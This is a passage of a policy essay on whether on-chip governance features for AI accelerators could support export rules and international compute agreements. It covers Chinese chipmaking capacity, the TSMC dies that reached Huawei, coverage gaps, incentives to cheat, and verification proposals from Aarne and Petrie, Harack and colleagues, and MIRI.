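SMIC's production depends on machines from abroad. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Those machines will keep working for years if SMIC can maintain them, so blocking further sales limits SMIC's growth more than its current output. China can still legally buy one suitable ASML model, the NXT:1980Di. The proposed MATCH Act is intended to stop those sales.

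Chinese companies have made progress in building DUV lithography machines. In July 2026, Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five immersion machines, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Chipmakers are testing them for 28-nanometre production, which is several generations behind what SMIC makes with imported machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares planned Chinese output of five machines a year with 130 at ASML.

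EUV is much further away. James reports that a Chinese prototype exists but has made no chips. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source and said that 90 percent of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source means fewer wafers an hour. The light source is also only one part of a machine with more than 100,000 components.

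Low and colleagues use ASML's history to forecast when China will have machines in large-scale commercial use. They expect DUV machines capable of 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, and commercial production with them began in 2019. If China takes the same 13 years from now, it will reach that stage in 2039.

Low and colleagues acknowledge that one company's history is a weak basis for a forecast. China might be quicker than ASML because it has strong state support and can learn from what ASML did. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects fully Chinese DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His EUV forecast differs less from Low and colleagues' than it seems to, because ASML's own machines spent 13 years at the pre-commercial stage. The late 2030s therefore seem a reasonable guess for EUV, while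 DUV is more likely to come early.

### How did TSMC's dies get to Huawei?

TSMC is the most important fab that an American rule would cover, and it has already made AI dies for a buyer it wasn't allowed to serve. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through Sophgo, a Chinese company that Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. A later teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC.

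The $500 million is consistent with the 2 million chips that CSIS says Huawei allegedly obtained through front companies. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, it would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, so 2 million working dies would mean a yield of about 50 percent, which is plausible for TSMC.

The two million dies that one customer obtained with a false story are enough for a million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. That is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's entire estimated output in 2026.

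A rule requiring governance features might have helped, but only if TSMC had recognised the design as an accelerator rather than accepting a customer's claim that the chip was for something else. TSMC would then have refused to make the dies without security blocks, and Huawei would have needed usage licences to run the chips. The die's size should have been a warning, since at 665 square millimetres it is almost five times as large as Huawei's phone chip.

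#### What changed afterwards?

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department told foundries to presume that advanced logic chips were restricted accelerators unless an approved designer or packaging company vouched for them. Enforcement seems to have been weak, since in August 2026 a member of Congress was still asking the government to make sure chipmakers check their customers properly, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

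Under a stricter rule that followed in November 2026, fabs can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge how powerful a chip is (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). The rule covers chips made on processes as far back as 16 and 14 nanometres, which are about ten years old. TSMC reportedly responded by pausing shipments of such chips to Chinese designers, including chips for phones, televisions and cars.

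This principle is right for governance features too, because a foundry has the full layout and doesn't need to rely on the customer's description of it. But the pause also shows that a foundry that has to be certain and has no quick way to check stops serving harmless customers along with the dangerous ones.

#### Where do China's AI chips come from?

Most of the AI computing power in China probably comes from TSMC dies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of the country's total, which was therefore roughly 2 million. Huawei's 800,000 accelerators from 2025 would account for at most another third, and many of those also had TSMC dies. Most of the rest came in legally from companies such as Nvidia.

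A fab rule would therefore deal with smuggled chips more easily than with Chinese-made ones. Once the rule was in force, a new Nvidia accelerator would carry the feature even if it were smuggled into Shenzhen, but a die made by SMIC would lack it.

### Could older or smaller fabs make useful accelerators?

Fabs can make chips capable of training AI models on processes older than 7 nanometres. TSMC made Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, on a 12-nanometre process that required no EUV lithography, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. Foundries such as GlobalFoundries in the United States and UMC in Taiwan have processes of roughly this generation.

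A V100 can perform about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an eighth as many as an H100. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could repeat the Grok 4 training run in five months, and matching it would take about 800,000 V100s. If each wafer provided 30 working dies, that would be fewer than 27,000 wafers. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month could finish them in about six weeks.

Running them would be harder. At 300 watts each, 800,000 chips would use 240 megawatts, compared with 70 megawatts for the H100s. They would also need eight times as many connections and would spend some of their time waiting for data from each other. No one who wanted the most advanced model would choose this route, but a government that has money and electricity and can't get better chips could take it if it can find enough memory. That is probably why the newest American rule goes back as far as 16 nanometres.

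Most older fabs are in places where the United States has influence, but there are many more of them than the 20 or so facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. A rule that covered older fabs would need far more inspectors, and nearly all the wafers they checked would be for ordinary products.

28-nanometre processes are much less promising for making training chips. Google made its first TPU on such a process in 2015, but only to run models that had already been trained. China's own DUV machines are being tested at this level, so for now they would add little to its supply of accelerators.

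A new fab in a country that now has none is the least likely source of AI chips outside the rule. ASML has almost 99 percent of the market for immersion DUV machines and all of the market for EUV machines, so the Dutch government would know about any large order. Designing a leading AI chip on a 5-nanometre process also costs over $500 million, according to CSIS. Even Dongguan Guangmao, with support from Huawei's engineers and a Chinese city, was still preparing for production more than two years after it was founded.

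## What does incomplete coverage do to an agreement?

Old chips and outside fabs both leave the world with accelerators that lack the governance feature. Coverage, the share of usable AI computing power on chips that have the feature, combines these gaps into one number:

*coverage = new share × fab share × design share*

The new share is the fraction of the world's installed computing power that comes from chips made after the rule began. The fab share is the fraction of that new computing power from participating fabs. The design share is the fraction of the participating fabs' output whose designs include the feature.

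If the shares are 70, 90 and 95 percent, coverage is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60 percent. A participating fab refuses to make accelerators without the feature, so the design share should in theory be 100 percent. It could be lower if the rule exempts gaming GPUs or designs already in production, or if a fab fails to recognise an accelerator.

| Case | New share | Fab share | Design share | Coverage |
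|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 70% | 90% | 95% | 60% |
| Two years later | 95% | 90% | 95% | 81% |
| Every fab takes part | 70% | 100% | 95% | 67% |
| Every design has the feature | 70% | 90% | 100% | 63% |
| Outside fabs make 40% of new computing power | 70% | 60% | 95% | 40% |
| Half the designs are exempt | 70% | 90% | 50% | 32% |

If computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, new chips make up 70 percent of it after about 16 months. Waiting two more years then raises coverage more than recruiting every remaining fab would. But waiting increases only the new chips' share, so coverage in this example can't exceed 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, even when the old chips' share is negligible.

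The real fab share would be higher at first. Chinese companies account for only about 3 percent of the AI computing power made in 2026, so a rule that covered all other fabs would start with a share of about 97 percent.

### Why the average misleads

An agreement usually forbids a particular activity, such as training a model above a certain size. Even with 97 percent of chips covered, the agreement fails if one party has enough uncovered chips to carry out that activity.

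The number of chips needed for a training run is:

*chips = operations / (operations per second per chip × seconds available)*

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. How significant that is depends heavily on where an agreement sets its limit on training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest limit considered here and would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans.

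| Size of training run | Operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Share of the 40 million H100-equivalents in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.0007% |
| Systemic-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 0.007% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 0.4% |
| 125 times Grok 4 (three years of growth at the recent rate) | 6 × 10²⁸ | 18 million | 45% |

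With 99 percent coverage, 400,000 H100-equivalents would still lack the feature. If thousands of universities and small companies held them, nobody could repeat the Grok 4 training run without buying or borrowing many more chips. If one government held them all, it could repeat the run in a little over a month, provided it could keep that many chips working together. Scher and colleagues make the same point when they write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips".

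The chips may not even have to be in one building. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, and that one project, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise them only every 38 minutes. It's unclear whether this approach can match the largest training runs, but it makes small, scattered stocks of uncovered chips a greater concern.

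### The case that the gap is fatal

The uncovered chips would be concentrated in China, because a US-led rule would leave out Chinese fabs, and China is also the country the rule's backers would most want to restrain. The fab share could therefore be 97 percent worldwide but close to zero for a secret Chinese government project, which wouldn't have to defeat any security blocks. China's 2026 output of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents is more than seven times what the Grok 4 training run would need over 100 days.

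The gap would also affect the countries bound by the rule. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, that states often won't bind themselves unless their counterparts are similarly bound. An American government that believed China was training whatever it liked on Huawei's chips would probably not hold its own companies to a limit for long.

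Aarne and Petrie mostly accept this reasoning. They point out that an actor willing to break the rules openly would move its work to chips without the feature, so restricting only some data centres achieves little more than monitoring them would. They also think most real policy goals require some assurance that everyone relevant is following the rules.

#### How uncovered chips change the incentive to cheat

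Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to test whether two rival blocs would keep an agreement. The present balance of power continues if both keep it, but if one cheats, a race begins, which one side wins unless a catastrophe harms both. They calculate that the agreement could hold if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance, cheating first gives at most a 75 percent chance of winning, and both sides believe the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 percent.

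A stripped-down version shows where coverage comes in. Let the present balance be worth 1, winning 1.5, and losing or catastrophe 0. Cheating is then worth:

*(1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning × 1.5*

With a 75 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.01, almost exactly what the cheater gives up. Since catastrophe is surely worse than merely losing, keeping the agreement is better. If a hidden stock of uncovered chips raises the chance of winning to 90 percent, cheating is worth 1.22 at the same risk, and the risk would have to exceed 26 percent before cheating became unattractive. If the hidden chips give no advantage and the chance of winning stays at 50 percent, cheating is worth less than 1 even with no risk of catastrophe.

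The values are invented, and no government has preferences this simple. But as the calculation shows, the concern should be how much of a lead the uncovered chips could give someone. A million slow accelerators might give a country no lead over a rival with 50 million fast ones.

### The case that the gap is tolerable

The best argument on the other side is that someone who wants to overtake the leading developers needs far more chips than Grok 4's cluster has. If the compute used for frontier training runs keeps growing at the recent rate for three more years, a single run would take 18 million H100s for 100 days. That is about 16 years of Chinese production at the 2026 level, and although Chinese production will grow, so will production elsewhere.

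Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement only has to govern the frontier as it advances. Better training methods let people with few chips do more, but they also help people with many chips, who stay ahead and can use their stronger models for defence. A model that would be alarming today might therefore be manageable by the time a small group can train it.

Scher and colleagues disagree, because some attacks, such as those using biological weapons, may be much cheaper than the defence against them, and even a good defence may arrive too late. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 145,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,800 in four years. The objection has less force if the worry is that one country will dominate another, since that depends on which country is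 ahead.

#### Rules with a narrower aim

If a rule isn't meant to restrain China, its coverage should be calculated for the people it targets.

The fab share would be close to 100 percent for smuggled accelerators, which are mainly Nvidia's, and similarly high for American AI companies. Old chips would account for the rest of the smuggled accelerators, and that gap would shrink as buyers wanted newer models. A regulator could also reach the American companies' old chips, because these companies have known addresses and a lot to lose. Huawei's chips hardly matter to either rule.

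Small criminal or terrorist groups are a harder case. Aarne and Petrie accept that such groups will always be able to get some uncovered chips, such as gaming GPUs, and could use them to run or adjust a finished model. They argue that covered chips could keep a powerful model's weights from leaving protected hardware, so these groups would have nothing powerful to run. This works only for models whose weights developers keep secret. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of the developers have published the weights, and future chips cannot make those weights secret again.

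So the gap in coverage probably makes a low, fixed limit unworkable if it is meant to bind a state with its own fabs. The gap matters much less for a rule against smuggling, or for one meant to govern only the world's largest training runs.

### Would the rule drive buyers to other chips?

So far we have assumed that the fab share is fixed, but the rule itself could lower it. If buyers dislike the feature and choose chips without it, fabs outside the agreement earn more and coverage falls.

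A fab rule would leave most of the world's buyers few alternatives. The French, German or Israeli suppliers in CSIS's warning would normally have their leading accelerators made by TSMC, Samsung or Intel, so those chips would need the feature too. This is an advantage over a rule that applied only to American designers. Buyers could avoid the feature only by buying chips made in Chinese fabs, and Huawei already can't meet the demand for its chips. In the short run, demand from these buyers would raise the price of Chinese accelerators more than the number made. Over several years, the extra revenue could pay for more capacity.

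#### China's dispute with Nvidia

China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 is the closest thing to a test. In July the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with export controls. At the end of that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors and referred to calls in the US for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. In August Chinese officials reportedly discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

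The H20 had no known governance feature, and Congress had not passed the bill that prompted the suspicion. A mandatory off-switch would presumably cause more trouble than the proposal did.

But the backdoor complaint may have been partly an excuse. China has spent years trying to build its own chip industry, and the H20 was a poor product by Nvidia's standards. Officials had also reportedly taken offence when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim of such sales was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Each would be a reason to discourage purchases even if nobody had proposed a tracking feature.

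Later events support this reading. By July 2026, China was considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy 200,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Chinese companies had asked for more than twice as many. In November, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million. The companies evidently want American chips despite what their government says about backdoors, though they might be less willing to buy a chip that an American official could turn off.

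#### Governance features or export controls?

Export controls forbid a sale, while a governance feature changes the product. Both could push buyers towards Chinese chips, and people often conflate the two.

CNAS warned in 2024 that far-reaching export controls could lead to the "de-Americanization" of chip supply chains, and it offered on-chip features as a remedy. If a chip could enforce the terms of its own sale, the government could restrict particular users and uses instead of banning sales to whole countries.

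Most of the recent evidence also concerns export controls. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes a rule against Chinese companies renting chips abroad that they can't legally buy. Downing reports that Nvidia has imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chinese experts predict that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips, but that pressure concerns Nvidia's compliance with export rules. Global Times is a state newspaper, and the Chinese government would like American readers to believe this prediction. None of these buyers was choosing between a chip with a governance feature and the same chip without one.

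The effect of a feature therefore depends on what the United States offers in return. If it relaxed its export controls, as CNAS proposed, Chinese companies could legally buy much better chips than they can now, and some would accept the feature to get them, though the Chinese government might still refuse on their behalf. If the United States kept its existing controls and required the feature as well, China would get nothing in exchange for the added suspicion. The Chip Security Act is closer to this second arrangement, although it requires much less than an off-switch.

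Ansari adds a reason to expect resistance outside China as well. Remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over infrastructure that other countries depend on. Ansari thinks better engineering can't remove this objection. Spreading the power to disable chips among several governments might remove it, but nobody has designed this in detail.

### Is the chance to act shrinking?

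A fab rule needs leverage over fabs. Ansari argues that this leverage is running out because chip manufacturing is spreading beyond a few allied democracies, developers are learning to train models across scattered machines, and better methods are reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

Ansari compares these trends with the five and a half to eight years needed to develop and deploy on-chip mechanisms. The window closes around 2032 in the pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one. Development that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which is too late in the pessimistic scenario and between one and a half and four years early in the optimistic one.

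The problem may be worse than this comparison suggests, because coverage has to be maintained. The fast growth in computing power that makes old chips unimportant would also make covered chips less important if fabs outside the rule caught up. Suppose coverage reaches 90 percent, and from then on half of all new computing power comes from those fabs. If total computing power still grows 2.5-fold each year, coverage falls to 53 percent within three years.

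#### Objections

The dates are the weakest part of the argument. They mark two scenarios, and Ansari doesn't derive them from a model of how chip manufacturing spreads. The experts Ansari cites disagree. One describes Chinese chipmaking as "generations behind" in important areas, another sees Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs, and a third considers Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". The forecasts for lithography machines suggest that China won't use its own EUV machines on a large commercial scale until the late 2030s. Manufacturing could therefore stay concentrated for some years after 2036, although China may make many less efficient chips in the meantime.

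A second difficulty is that the window depends partly on politics. If China became able to make leading accelerators, the United States could no longer impose a feature on everyone, but the two countries could still agree on one. Two or three countries with advanced fabs are few enough to negotiate with each other.

The argument can also lead to a different conclusion from Ansari's, which is that if time is short, the obvious response is to use something faster than a new die. Harack and colleagues think that verification hardware outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. That seems optimistic for deployment, but even a few years would be faster than a new die. A hurried mandate would not help either. Ansari opposes laws that assume immature technology already works and prefers that governments pay for the research first.

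Ansari is right that delay makes things harder, because every year adds uncovered chips and outside capacity. That is a good reason to fund prototypes now, but weaker evidence that 2032 is a deadline.

### Agreements in which rivals' fabs take part

The fab share reaches 100 percent only if the Chinese fabs join, and they would join only an agreement that also bound the United States. Three detailed proposals describe what such an agreement could look like. They differ mainly in how much they rely on the chip.

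#### A shared guarantee processor

Aarne and Petrie would like every state that can make AI chips to add a guarantee processor to at least a large share of its data-centre accelerators. They describe two kinds of agreement.

In a verification-based agreement, the processors only report. Each state proves that it is following the agreed rules, and if it stops, the others retaliate, probably by dropping the rules themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processors enforce the rules, and accept new ones only if all or most of the member states have signed them. A state then can't quickly abandon the rules, because its existing chips would keep enforcing them. It would first have to make new accelerators without the processor, which would give the others time to react.

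That warning time depends on the limit. At China's 2026 rate of production, making enough chips for a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's would take about seven weeks, while making enough to pass MIRI's limit would take a few hours. Aarne and Petrie mention a more radical possibility, deliberately dividing the supply chain so that no bloc can make chips alone. China would have to stop pursuing self-sufficiency, and it's hard to see why it would.

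Enforcement in the chip also creates a danger. If one state secretly found a way to unlock its own accelerators, it could race ahead while everyone else's chips still obeyed the rules, and it could refuse to sign any change that would release them. In a verification-based agreement, the other states could respond at once. Although their proposal is about restrictive hardware, Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-based agreements to be more stable in most circumstances, provided that nobody can do decisive damage within hours of cheating. This weakens the case for using an off-switch to enforce agreements between states.

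One proposal is a census of chips without the processor. It would start from chipmakers' sales records, and even owners with fairly few chips would have to register them. Inspectors would make random visits to check that registered chips were still there and that nobody had built them into a large cluster. The agreement could limit the size of such clusters, and owners would send some of the old chips back for retrofitting. Fabs and chipmaking machines would also be registered. Gaming GPUs would probably be exempt.

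Aarne and Petrie expect the census to find nearly all the chips fairly easily, because a few large companies own most of them. They admit that it couldn't rule out secret government data centres, since a government can make companies falsify their records. They hope to reduce the uncounted computing power to a level comparable with gaming GPUs and other minor sources. Even a census that found 99 percent of today's global stock would miss 400,000 H100-equivalents, so that coverage may be good enough for a moving frontier but not for a fixed limit.

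#### Verification outside the chip

Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries will use AI for secret work that an agreement must cover. They still conclude that states could verify rules about computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

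They doubt that new features in the die are the way to do it. Such features raise fears of backdoors, would take a long time to spread as new chips replace old ones, and might need the active participation of both Nvidia and Huawei.

One of their alternatives puts the verification hardware in the network:

1. A device in the data centre records a cryptographic commitment to all the traffic between machines. This is a short string that identifies the data without revealing it.
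2. The other side receives the commitment.
3. Later, the data centre's owner loads the original data into a neutral data centre that the two sides have built and guard together.
4. Computers there check that the data matches the commitment.
5. They run agreed tests on it and report only whether the work followed the rules.

The network device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make it together at an older fab and inspect it more easily than they could inspect an accelerator. Harack and colleagues' other approach uses the confidential computing features that some leading accelerators already have.

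The network approach has a great advantage for coverage because it works for any accelerator behind the device, no matter who made it or when. An H100 from 2022 and a Huawei chip from SMIC count equally. The agreement then depends on how many accelerators are in declared and inspected buildings, rather than on the three shares in the formula. States would still have to decide whether to include older accelerators and gaming GPUs. Harack and colleagues note that leaving out weaker hardware would make the agreement much easier to carry out. They rely on satellites and intelligence agencies for undeclared sites.

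#### Gathering the chips together

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, is the strictest of the three. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each would have a veto. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, under continuous monitoring. Member states would update their registers of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

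Fabs would have to accept monitoring or stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap total production so that no member could build up a large stock and then leave. Countries outside the coalition would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them. Taiwan makes most of the world's leading accelerators but might not be able to sign the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

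On-chip features are one of six monitoring methods in the draft, alongside inspectors, cameras, power measurements, declarations of what the chips are doing, and repeat runs to check those declarations. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. Chips without on-chip features can therefore keep running, but only where inspectors can watch them. Secure features might later remove the need to gather the chips together. Scher and colleagues think these features would take two to five years to develop, plus one to two years to retrofit old chips if that is possible.

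The draft's weak point is chips that a member hides. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. They set the threshold at 16 chips because a cluster that small would need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But about 290 H100s could pass it in 100 days, and they are not confident of finding a hidden cluster of that size. To find such clusters, the draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and inspections at short notice. It would also restrict research into better training methods, since each improvement reduces the number of chips that someone has to hide.
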